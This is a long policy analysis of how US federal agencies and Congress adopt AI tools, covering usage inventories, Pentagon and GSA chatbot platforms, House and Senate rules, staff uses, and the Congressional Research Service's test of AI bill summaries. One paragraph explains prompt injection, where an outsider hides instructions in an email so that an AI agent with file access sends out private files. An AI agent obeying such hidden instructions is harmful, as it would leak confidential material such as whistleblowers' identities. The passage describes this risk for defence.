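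Without those two agencies, the total still grew by about 40 percent in 2025. That is probably closer to the real pace, though it may also include some catching up in reporting. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* for 2024 had 241 entries, 1,507 percent more than the year before, and the department linked the increase to better data collection.

Agencies also differ in what they count as an AI use. Brookings found that some listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as separate uses, occasionally several times, while others left them out. Many entries have no permanent identifier, so researchers can't reliably follow a project from one year to the next. GAO found duplicates and empty fields in the 2023 and 2024 inventories. It told 15 agencies in 2023 to correct their inventories, but none of the nine it followed up with had satisfied it by July 2025.

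GAO still thought the data good enough to give a general picture of generative AI, and it checked that picture with most of the agencies. At 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses nearly doubled to 1,110. About 61 percent of the generative uses supported internal work, such as improving written communication, finding information or summarising reports. But 57 percent of the generative uses were still at the idea, purchasing or development stage.

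The 2025 list has a similar weakness. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial site that rebuilds the register from OMB's file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. Another 338 entries have no stage. Pilots and pre-deployment make up 59 percent of the uses with a stated stage, which matches Brookings' "nearly 60%", or 65 percent if retired uses are excluded. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put deployed or piloted uses at 1,818, which matches these counts only if the 338 entries without a stage are included. Deployed systems may therefore be less than a third of the total. Many of the rest could be running within a year or two, but they do not yet help with analysis.

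### Concentration in large agencies

Brookings sorted the reporting agencies by number of employees.

| Agency size | Agencies, 2025 | Average uses, 2024 | Average uses, 2025 | Share of all uses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000 staff) | 13 | 114 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 | about 22% |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2% |

Large agencies' share of the uses has grown from 69 percent in 2024. NASA accounts for about half of that change, and without it the share would be about 73 percent in 2025. Five agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) each reported more than 300 uses, and together they reported over half of the total.

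These averages exaggerate the difference in uses per employee. An agency of 500 people with five uses has one for every 100 staff, while a department of 100,000 with 211 uses has about one for every 470. Small agencies may also have fewer tasks that suit AI. Brookings thinks that large agencies also adopt more AI because they have the resources to experiment, which small ones often lack.

The executive's lead over Congress therefore varies by committee. The committees that oversee veterans' health care or the Justice Department deal with agencies that have hundreds of AI projects, while a committee that oversees a small commission may deal with an agency that has no more AI than the committee's own staff have.

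Comparisons of risky uses over time are unreliable because the definition changed. The Biden administration flagged AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety, while the current label applies only if the AI is "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies flagged 351 uses in 2024 and 445 in 2025, but the flagged share of all uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Of the uses Brookings could match across both years, 32 lost their label, including nine Justice Department uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

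Even within the Department of Homeland Security, offices applied the test for high-impact AI differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses high-impact. Most of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the risk information the Office of Management and Budget requires.

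### GenAI.mil

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, reports nothing to the inventory but publishes user numbers for its own platform, GenAI.mil. The platform opened in December 2025 and gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models for office work. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this expansion as pushing AI deeper into everyday military work.

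Officials' figures for GenAI.mil's use don't agree. The Department of War announced more than a million unique users two months after the launch, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told an audience that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly reported 1.5 million daily users.

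GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July, as Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In late September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people out of 3 million had ever used the platform. He thought that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). But that same week a senior official said that the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week, the figure in the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

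Mazol's half million is the most believable figure for regular users. The Department of War (2026) said in June that over 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 90 million prompts would be only about 56 per person, or roughly two a week, so many of those people must have tried the platform and seldom gone back. Half a million is a sixth of the workforce, so if each regular user became 30 percent more productive, a purely hypothetical gain, and nobody else did, the department would become 5 percent more productive.

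The department makes a much larger claim in its June statement, crediting GenAI.mil with "cutting many tasks from months to days", but it gives no measurements. It also counts hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are tools that carry out steps of a job without a person prompting each one. That count doesn't show how many of the agents are still used or whether they do the job well.

The speed of the Pentagon's rollout suggests that a large, cautious organisation can change its habits quickly when its leaders decide to, which is a problem for the theory that institutions adapt at a steady pace. Michael said use was low before December because staff had not known where to find AI tools, what they could use them for or what the rules were. The Pentagon then provided one portal with a well-known model, and the portal passed a million users within two months. Computing power may be a harder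 limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned in September that "We don't have the capacity" for AI in everything, and wanted staff to use models no bigger than the task needs.

Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports owed to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Committees rely on such reports to learn about programmes whose records they can't see. They benefit if AI gets the reports to them sooner, but if nobody at the Pentagon checks the drafts carefully, committee staff have to do it.

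### USAi and other civilian chatbots

The closest equivalent for civilian agencies is USAi, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, launched in August 2025. GSA described it as a secure place for agencies to experiment with chat, code generation and document summaries at no cost. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told MeriTalk (2026) that it was not meant to be an "end-all, be-all". Many agencies can reach models only through one or two large cloud companies, and USAi gives them a wider choice. MeriTalk reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, but this figure can't be compared with the Pentagon's, which counts people.

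USAi could provide some of the missing evidence about results, because it records how people use the models and gives each agency access to the data. In February 2026, GSA intended to publish findings from the first six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). Usage records would show which tools staff return to, which is better evidence than a list of planned uses. To learn whether the staff's work improved, GSA would also need to compare it with similar work done without the tools.

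Many civilian employees have access to a chatbot through their agency. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the CFO Act agencies, the two dozen largest, had offered at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Regular use could be much lower than access, judging by the Pentagon's figures.

Prices are rising too. USAi stopped being free at the start of September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). GSA justifies the fee by saying that it passes on the discounts it negotiates and handles buying and testing (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). That same month, OpenAI replaced its flat fee for agencies with a discounted price based on use, while deals with Anthropic and for Google's Gemini were about to expire (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based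 OneGov discount with OpenAI*).

Much of the growth in civilian use therefore happened while the tools were free or nearly free. Under usage pricing, heavy users cost more than occasional ones, so managers have a reason to limit use by the employees who benefit most. Whether agencies keep paying will indicate the tools' value better than sign-ups do, although large departments can absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

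### Staff and contractors

Agencies have few AI specialists. Brookings examined more than 56,000 technical job listings that the government had posted since 2016 and found that just under 3 percent mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8 percent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such listings during a hiring drive under President Biden. From the start of 2025 until the Brookings study in April 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise, well under half the 2024 rate. These figures count listings rather than hires, and they miss some recent posts that were meant to speed up AI adoption but don't mention AI.

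Job cuts came soon after the hiring drive. Many of the AI specialists were still on probation, which can last up to three years and makes new federal employees easier to dismiss. Nobody knows how many left. *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, reports that nearly every member of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, a small team that built software for urgent military problems, resigned in April 2025. The paper also blames a pay and job classification system that dates from the 1940s, when the government mostly hired clerks.

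Agencies need people who can tell whether an AI system works, even if an analyst can use one to summarise a report without a specialist nearby. Officials at the Defense Department and NASA told GAO that some users don't understand how generative AI reaches its answers and may trust it too much. The wider staff cuts make this worse, since experienced staff are the ones who spot plausible-looking mistakes. The cuts also mean that part of any gain from AI only replaces lost labour. After the 12 percent fall in civilian staff, those who remained had to do about 14 percent more on average to keep total output the same.

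Contractors fill some of the gap. Most entries in the 2025 inventory don't identify the developer, but more than 1,600 do. Of these, contractors worked on 72 percent of the systems already deployed, and agencies built the rest alone. The split is about even for projects not yet deployed. Brookings offers two explanations: agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to turn them into working systems. The hiring figures make the second explanation more likely, but the data can't settle the question.

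Dependence on contractors makes the executive's lead less secure. An agency that can't examine its vendor's system will struggle to understand the results or explain them to Congress. Other branches can also usually buy the same commercial products if they have the money, but the agencies' records and knowledge of their own programmes are much harder for a legislature to acquire.

GAO also asked 12 agencies what obstacles they faced in using generative AI. Officials at ten named existing federal policy, such as privacy rules. Eight had trouble getting computing power or other technical resources, seven were short of funding and six found it hard to hire or train people. GSA, NASA and Veterans Affairs had waited for security approval of commercial cloud services. GAO finished this work in July 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, so some of the delays have probably eased. But GAO found similar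 obstacles in later work on Veterans Affairs, and Brookings still described slow approvals in 2026. Brookings adds that agencies start to plan a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost by the time the money arrives.

The shortage of measured results can slow adoption. According to the Partnership for Public Service, members of Congress who control appropriations are wary of large AI investments and want to know what pilots have achieved before funding more.

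### Enforcing the president's orders

Some entries in the inventory give early support to Rozenshtein's prediction that AI will tighten the president's control of the bureaucracy. FedScoop found that three agencies within Health and Human Services had reported using AI to check compliance with executive orders or other administration policies. One of them, the Administration for Children and Families, has two tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Ueland has suggested going further and using AI on policy documents to keep agencies "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent".

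The tools at Health and Human Services compare documents with orders the president has already issued, which a team of lawyers could do more slowly. They are still far from a model that decides what the president would want. But a White House that can have every grant checked in a week depends less on officials to apply its orders as intended.

The inventory is a weak test of how far central control has gone because it does not cover AI deployed through DOGE. DOGE worked across many agencies at once, so its projects would be some of the most relevant evidence.

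## AI in House and Senate offices

Congress requires agencies to list their AI uses but publishes no list of its own. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI in Congress, complained in FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* that neither chamber publishes its approved tools or its criteria for approving them. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from budget testimony, leaked memos and interviews with staff. On that evidence, Congress got official chatbots at about the same time as much of the executive branch, but its staff use them more for writing than for checking what agencies do.

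### What the House allows

The House's early guidance, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency*, forbade offices to share internal documents, including drafts of bills, speeches and press releases, with AI tools. That ruled out most of the work a legislative office might want help with.

The rules have since loosened. In 2024 the Committee on House Administration, which manages the chamber's internal operations, held a private meeting with House officers and outside experts about how much AI use to allow in legislative work. About 150 chiefs of staff attended, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House adopted a chamber-wide AI policy that September. In a report three months later, the Committee on House Administration (2024)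 said it had interviewed offices and mapped their routine work to find tks that AI could help with. It had also brought in officials from GSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology for advice. Both are executive agencies, so Congress got some of its early AI expertise from the branch it oversees.

Under the current guidance, staff may use a chatbot to draft bills but not to finalise them. They may also use it to draft replies to constituents, as long as they don't identify the constituent to it. The House also bans deepfakes and the use of AI for personnel decisions.

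House staff can choose between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, Wilson says in Tews's *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026). The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in summer 2025. It already ran on Microsoft software, and officials thought Copilot would keep congressional work inside one secure system. Representative Stephanie Bice said at a hearing that 150 members' offices had licences by mid-December (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). From January 2026, every member, committee, leadership and support office could get them.

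That was a month after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, so the House was not far behind the executive branch in giving its people a chatbot. But the rollout began with members' personal offices and reached the committees that oversee agencies later.

By August 2026 staff were using roughly half of the 6,000 Copilot licences, and the House had extended the deal. The figure understates how many people use AI, because some prefer another chatbot. One former senior Republican aide told the Post that his office had subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude. The figure may also overstate Copilot's popularity, because some licence holders may rarely use it. The House has not published how often they do, but fewer than a third of the people who had tried the Pentagon's platform used generative AI nearly every day.

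### What the Senate allows

In 2023 the Senate let staff use ChatGPT and early chatbots from Google and Microsoft, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. A framework in October 2025 created one tier of approval for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were the first tools approved for official data. The chief information officer of the Senate Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's computers, approved all three in a memo on 9 March 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

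Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat and get one licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, all for free, according to the memo in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. This is broader than the House's offer, because House offices have to sign up for Copilot and in theory need a written AI policy first.

The memo left out Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was then in a dispute with the Trump administration, as the radio station WDBO noted. Yet Claude was the most commonly used chatbot, both at home and for official duties, among the more than a dozen Democratic senators the news site NOTUS interviewed that April. Some of that work may have involved only public information, but the approved list clearly doesn't determine which chatbots senators themselves use.

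The free licences were at first promised for one fiscal year. In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026), the Sergeant at Arms asked appropriators for $2.8 million to continue them beyond fiscal 2026, so that offices would not have to pay for them from their own budgets. She also described an AI working group of more than 300 members from 78 Senate offices, which meets online to compare what works and what doesn't.

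### What staff use the tools for

Some of the reported uses add analytical capacity. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. Senator Brian Schatz, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, used AI to analyse the many grant requests he receives from nonprofits. This task suits a language model well because the requests arrive as text, his office already has all of them, and staff can reread the important ones before any money is spent.

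A tool can also help by giving an office more time. Zachary Florman, the communications director for a California Democrat, says he can't code. When a colleague wanted to know when the House clerk announces the next week's bills, Florman found no good way to find out, so he built a bot that tracks floor action in real time (Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026)). The bot doesn't analyse anything, but hearing about a vote earlier can give an aide time to do more than Google the subject, which is all the former aide quoted by the Brennan Center often had time to do.

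Hearing preparation is harder to judge. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and to help write members' questions. AI could suggest people whom neither the staff nor the lobbyists would have thought of, though someone still has to find out who pays each witness. A chatbot can also propose sensible questions about a budget document in seconds, which helps an aide who covers several subjects, but the agency can give the same document to a similar model and prepare its answers. The questions an agency is unprepared for usually draw on information it didn't expect the committee to have, which tends to come from the committee's own files or from people inside the agency.

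Amendments are another doubtful case. One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. A member who can file more amendments has more chances to change an agency's budget, but someone still has to understand what each one would take from a programme. AI-drafted text also makes more work for the House's drafting attorneys, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

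Much of the other reported use only produces more text. Staff have chatbots write speeches and press releases and turn policy into talking points. Thinking up acronyms for bill titles was an early favourite. District offices translate information about federal help into several languages, which helps constituents but gives the member no new information about the programmes. One Democratic staffer's office has looked into feeding a chatbot the member's past statements to imitate the member's voice. A Republican press secretary whose office has stricter limits thought other offices had an unfair advantage. With more AI, the press secretary said, "We could churn out so many op-eds". If every office did so, each op-ed would probably get less attention, and aides would have more to read.

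AI-generated text from one office can make more work for others. In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with gibberish, followed by a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's answer, apparently without reading it. Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself and that most staff use such tools. The summary broke no House rule. Members had filed hundreds of amendments to the bill, and offices rely on the summaries because few can read every amendment in full. Luna's office saved a few minutes, but other offices that wanted to know what the amendment did had to read its text.

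Pentagon officials already use AI to write some of the reports they must send to Congress. If a committee aide pastes one into Copilot and reads only the summary, it's possible that nobody in either branch has read the report itself.

Copilot won't produce text that criticises a party, politician or political group, including tweets that attack Democrats or Republicans. This keeps a taxpayer-funded tool out of partisan attacks, and Congress loses little analysis, because attack lines contain little of it. The restriction would do more harm if it also blocked oversight work. Many cabinet secretaries are politicians, so an aide preparing hostile questions about a secretary's record might be refused. The aide could switch to ChatGPT or Claude, so the filter probably moves political writing to other chatbots more than it prevents it.

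Measured gains are as scarce in Congress as in the agencies. One of the few figures comes from Sydney Broome, a 22-year-old press secretary to a Louisiana Democrat, who told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. Before a town hall in a city she didn't know well, she asked Claude for a list of the local newspapers, television stations and reporters, and then phoned each one. Checking the list took almost no extra work because she had to make the calls anyway. Checking an answer about Medicare takes much more. Senator Tommy Tuberville discusses Medicare and other subjects with ChatGPT on long drives across Alabama. He compared it to talking to an expert, but added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct." Staff also report that chatbots sometimes invent bills.

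Finding patterns in constituents' complaints about agencies is a promising use of AI, but House rules largely prevent it. Constituents who can't get an answer from an agency often ask their member of Congress to step in, and these complaints are some of the fire alarms on which congressional oversight depends. At the December hearing, Representative Norma Torres, a California Democrat, said that her office had returned more than $23 million to constituents by August 2025, which she regarded as a sign of how often agencies fail to respond. A model that could read thousands of such cases might reveal that one benefits office keeps rejecting the same kind of claim, a pattern no single caseworker would see. The rules sensibly keep constituents' information out of chatbots, because case files are full of medical and financial details. Staff could remove the names first, but that takes time and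 doesn't always hide who the person is.

### Agents and the case for caution

The Senate's chatbots also can't search for documents. Copilot Chat has no access to internal drives, shared folders, email or Teams messages, and can read only what a user puts into the prompt. A committee aide who wants to check an agency's latest answer against a letter it sent three years ago has to remember that the letter exists, find it and paste it in. AI agents could search for it themselves. Agencies are ahead of the Senate in this respect, and use AI to search their own information so routinely that OMB lets them report this use collectively.

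When Hemingway testified in April 2026, the Senate had not yet reviewed AI agents, though more than 40 reviews of other AI tools were under way. She said her office would review agents in fiscal 2027, which began that October, and gave booking plane tickets as an example of what they can do. An agent that books flights would save staff some tedious work. One that could search ten years of a committee's correspondence would help oversight far more, but it would also be much riskier.

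An AI agent is risky when it can access private files and also reads messages from strangers. An outsider can hide instructions in an email or attachment, and the agent may follow them and send the outsider files. Congressional offices have to open messages from strangers all day, and their files contain the names of people who have reported wrongdoing inside agencies. One bad leak could scare off such sources, and a committee could lose more information than an agent would find for it.

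Hemingway said that attackers had successfully targeted some legislative branch organisations over the past year, and that her staff had searched the Senate's logs to find out which offices were affected. The intrusion into CBO's email in fall 2025 fits her description. Dependence on vendors is another worry, because Congress regulates the companies that supply the chatbots.

Hemingway's office is considering running AI models on site, so that offices could use AI without sending data to the cloud, and she requested money for a data scientist to lead the work. An on-site model could in principle be connected to sensitive files more safely, although hidden instructions could still mislead it. It would probably be weaker than the best commercial models, which companies mostly offer only through the cloud. Wilson has warned House appropriators against buying custom models through multiyear contracts,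 because she expects the models to be badly out of date before anyone can use them. The Senate could avoid most of that problem by designing its system so that staff can swap in newer models.

### Slow reviews, little training and obscure rules

Security review slows the adoption of AI in the House. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson told appropriators in March 2026 that every proposed tool goes through the same assessment, however small the risk. A minor update to a product already in use joins the same queue as a new system that would handle constituents' records. Approval can take more than a year, and some applicants never get a formal answer. AI companies release significant improvements every few months, so a product may be several versions newer by the time it is approved than when reviewers first saw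 it.

Wilson overstates the point in arguing that these delays don't make the House any more secure, since a badly built tool can do no damage until it is in use. But delays also carry a risk, because impatient staff can turn to accounts that nobody in the House has reviewed. One Republican aide exported all his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. When his boss wanted to discuss surveillance law on television, Claude immediately found a booker the aide had pitched before. The export also put years of his private exchanges with journalists outside the single system that House officials wanted Copilot to provide.

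House offices have gained access to AI tools faster than help with using them. The House opened Copilot to all offices in January 2026, and Microsoft began training staff in February. The House chief administrative officer's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding. Wilson told Tews that she still meets many staffers who have never logged on to ChatGPT, often because they have never had a free hour to try it. She has stopped giving large briefings because people there don't like to ask what they really want to know. She now visits one office at a time, goes through the rules and shows how different models answer the same prompt.

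Part of the difficulty is that each member of Congress runs an office as he or she likes, so the technology departments approve tools but avoid telling staff how to use them. Some members have adopted AI enthusiastically, and others have banned it. The Pentagon's leadership could give three million people the same portal and tell them to use it, but no one in either chamber has that power over its members.

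Most of the staff who spoke to the Post said they didn't know the rules. The aide with the database of reporters knew that constituents' data were off limits but was unsure about the rest. The former senior aide whose office paid for two chatbots called the result "a free-for-all". Someone who breaks the House's rules could in theory lose access to AI, be fired or even go to prison. But nobody the newspaper asked knew of a case in which either chamber had disciplined a staffer, and it is mostly up to staff to report violations, whether their own or a colleague's.

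Unclear rules probably hold back careful people more than careless ones. Broome won't let AI write anything in her boss's name because she considers it a grey area, although House guidance seems to allow it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has written detailed rules for her office. Her staff must take AI training, may use the tools to improve their work but not to generate finished speeches, and face unannounced spot checks. These rules are sensible, but they leave hundreds of other offices to solve the same problem separately.

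### What POPVOX asked for

In testimony, Wilson made three funding requests for fiscal 2027, totaling $2.15 million. The largest was $1 million for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH), an independent, nonpartisan House office. It would begin with six staff, who would train members' offices and committees, hold office hours and write practical guides. Wilson modelled it on the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a similarly small office that the House created because no existing one did the job.

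A further $500,000 would go to the House's technology department to hire more reviewers and sort proposed tools by risk. Small updates and products with a good security record in similar government settings would go through a faster process, while anything that handled members' or constituents' sensitive data would still get a full review. This is the most persuasive of the three requests because it addresses the complaint about delays without weakening the checks on the most sensitive data.

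The remaining $650,000 would pay for experiments in eight support offices. CBO would get $250,000, CRS $100,000 and six others, including the House Legislative Counsel, $50,000 each. GAO would get nothing because it already has an innovation lab. Each office would have to compare at least two products to avoid committing to one vendor too early, and the experts who do the work, not the technical staff, would run the trials. A tool that helped these offices would affect oversight more directly than another chatbot in a press office. But the money would last only one year, and an office that found a good tool would need another appropriation to keep it.

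The three requests are small relative to the legislative budget. The bill House appropriators approved in May 2026 would add about $50 million to the allowance for members' offices, more than 20 times the requests' combined cost.

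## AI in the research, audit and budget offices of Congress

Unlike a chatbot in one member's office, a good AI tool at CRS, GAO or CBO would help every member, because they all use the same research, audits and cost estimates. A bad one would spread its mistakes just as widely. When CRS had AI models summarise about 1,000 bills, fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards.

### The backlog of bill summaries

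The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes the summaries that appear beside bills on Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation. *Supercharged Summaries* (Irlbeck and Mittal, 2023) reports that 17,817 measures were introduced in the Congress of 2021–22. Twelve CRS analysts write the summaries, so each would have to finish about three every working day to cover all the measures.

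Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts can't keep up with bill summaries, and thousands of bills have a late summary or none, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. The newsletter's publisher wants CRS to change. Before a House hearing on CRS and AI in June 2026, the American Governance Institute's *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026) urged the committee to press CRS for faster analysis and more usable data.

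CRS prioritises the bills closest to a vote. It summarises about 97 percent of those that go to the floor, typically a day ahead, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026). The backlog therefore consists mostly of bills that never reach the floor. Some of them still matter, because Congress often folds small bills into large ones. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* explains that the small bill then effectively disappears from view on Congress.gov. A summary of the original bill would help an aide who finds an obscure clause in a huge spending package.

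### What CRS tested

In March 2024 Robert Newlen, then interim director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a House subcommittee that the service was looking at five AI models that might help with the "huge backlog", FedScoop reported. That July the Committee on House Administration (2024) encouraged the Library of Congress to prioritize this use of AI, although many of the Library's AI experiments still needed work.

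Newlen's successor, Karen Donfried, reported the results at the June 2026 hearing. CRS had tried six products built on large language models. Its employees reviewed 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and judged fewer than 90 fit to publish. Six products summarising 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, so either some products did not summarise every bill or the reviewers read only about half of the output.

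Accounts of the hearing differ on when the testing took place. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that it lasted two years, but First Branch Forecast, which quotes Donfried's written testimony, dates it to fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Newlen's remarks fit the earlier date better. CRS also used the free versions of the products, which often ran weaker models than the paid versions and had lower limits on document length.

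So the 3 percent describes free chatbots that were about two years old when Donfried testified. Models have improved greatly since then, particularly at working through long texts, and the figure is poor evidence of what a good model can do now. Several members nevertheless applied it to AI in general. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said it was a warning to policymakers against "a false sense of security". Donfried also drew a broader conclusion than a test of bill summaries from 2024 can support. When Representative Laurel Lee asked how AI might help offices answer constituents, Donfried advised her to "go to CRS first" because she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis, according to the Committee on House Administration.

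### What counted as failure

The reviewers asked whether CRS could publish a summary as it stood. That is a reasonable test for an office that wants to publish machine-written text directly on a public website, but it treats a summary with one wrong date the same as one that misunderstands the whole bill. It also combines four standards, so a model could have got its facts right most of the time and still failed on relevance, for example by listing every clause without showing which one mattered. Donfried did not explain how the failures were divided among the standards.

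For the backlog, the time an analyst needs to make an AI draft publishable is a more useful measure than the trial's pass rate, which is compatible with either a large or a small gain in output. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a summary from scratch. If correcting an AI draft takes one hour, the analyst can produce four times as many summaries, even if none of the drafts is publishable at first. If checking the draft against the bill takes three and a half hours, the gain is only 14 percent.

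Citizen Portal's two AI-written accounts of the hearing show how a flawed summary can still be useful. Both carry a notice asking readers to report errors. One, *Rep. Lee presses CRS on AI* (2026), refers to Donfried, who is a woman, as "he". The other wrongly places the hearing in a subcommittee instead of the full committee. An editor could fix both mistakes in a minute, and most of the rest agrees with what reporters in the room wrote. CRS would have been right to reject both articles as they stood, but as drafts they would have saved a human writer time.

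Donfried pointed out that bill summaries are harder than hearing reports in one respect, because they must explain how a bill would change existing law as well as describe the bill. Many bills consist largely of instructions to edit a statute. A bill might, for example, replace "2027" with "2030" in a section of farm law. A chatbot given only the bill could report that a date changes, but a competent analyst would look up the statute and write that the bill extends a loan programme by three years.

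Some of the failures may therefore have come from missing information. The House Clerk already has software, the comparative print suite, that shows how a bill would change current law. An obvious test would be to give a model that comparison along with the bill. It would also help to know how often CRS analysts' own first drafts go out unchanged, since an editor usually reads those drafts too.

First Branch Forecast's *Pulling Threads* reports that after the hearing, Nick Wagner of Learning Journey AI ran his own benchmark on the models mentioned there and found extremely high accuracy at very low cost. Newer models or an easier test could explain the difference from CRS's result, since accuracy is only one of the four standards. If CRS released its 3,000 summaries and the reviewers' marks, it would be easy to find out why the results differ, because introduced bills and CRS's published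 summaries of them are already public.

CRS plans to spend all of fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, according to Legis1, a company that sells a legislative data service. Staff elsewhere in Congress already use these commercial products, so the comparison will be more relevant than the old one. But companies will probably replace the models before the year is over. CRS would learn more from a fixed set of bills with agreed scoring rules, which it could run again in an afternoon whenever a new model came out. It should also record how long staff take to correct each model's output.

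### How accurate CRS has to be

Donfried defends the high bar as part of CRS's promise to Congress that its work will be confidential, objective, nonpartisan, authoritative and on time. She admitted at the hearing that these values conflict. When an office wants a fully cited memo by an impossible deadline, she said, someone at CRS phones the aide, asks what the member most urgently needs to know, and answers that. CRS gives up some depth to meet the deadline but does not lower its standard of accuracy. "Chatbots may provide you with the fastest answer," she said, but CRS would provide one that members could trust.

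The case for this is strong because Democrats and Republicans use the same CRS summary, and few of them read the bill afterwards. A mistake on Congress.gov can mislead hundreds of offices, along with journalists and the public, while a mistake in a chatbot's answer misleads only the office that asked. Members are also quick to suspect bias. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, told the hearing that he worried about partisan answers from chatbots. If CRS published even one slanted AI summary, it could lose the trust of half of Congress.

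First Branch Forecast objects that no tool can offer absolute certainty, and that waiting for it drives people to private products whose accuracy CRS can't control. It argues that CRS should give Congress the best analysis it can within its limits, say how confident it is, and let staff draw their own conclusions. Charlotte Lee, a user-experience specialist who worked on the comparative print suite, made a similar argument at a later House hearing. The suite can't compute every change in the law, and it prompts the user to check the ones it can't.

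Part of the delay is also unrelated to AI. CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to issue a document before starting work, even when a committee has already put the same text online. First Branch Forecast estimates that this can delay work by hours to weeks. CBO starts from any official copy it can find and may phone the committee with questions. Some CRS staff told the newsletter that they would like to do the same but that managers don't let them.

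The office of Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, took the opposite approach to CRS's. His staff built a tool that summarises introduced bills, sets out the parliamentary considerations, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement. Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, said in his opening statement that each analysis costs less than a dollar to run. At that price, analysing the roughly 17,000 bills in a Congress would cost less than $17,000. Steil called the tool "early proof" that AI can help members with oversight and legislative analysis.

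Self's tool proves that a small office can build one cheaply. Steil gave no figures for how often it is wrong, and the dollar cost leaves out the time staff spend building it and checking its output. Self's office can also tolerate errors that CRS can't, because the tool serves one member, whose aides know the bills he cares about and can ignore a bad suggestion. Its advice on floor strategy is useful to Self because it takes his side, whereas CRS has to serve his opponents equally well.

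Zachary Florman's bot is a better model for CRS in how it lets readers check its summaries. The bot began as an alert about floor action and is now a website, The Capitol Wire, that also summarises bills and gives arguments for and against them. According to Roll Call, each analysis has a verification section with page numbers, so a reader can compare the summary with the bill's text. Page numbers don't prevent errors, but they help a careful reader find them much faster.

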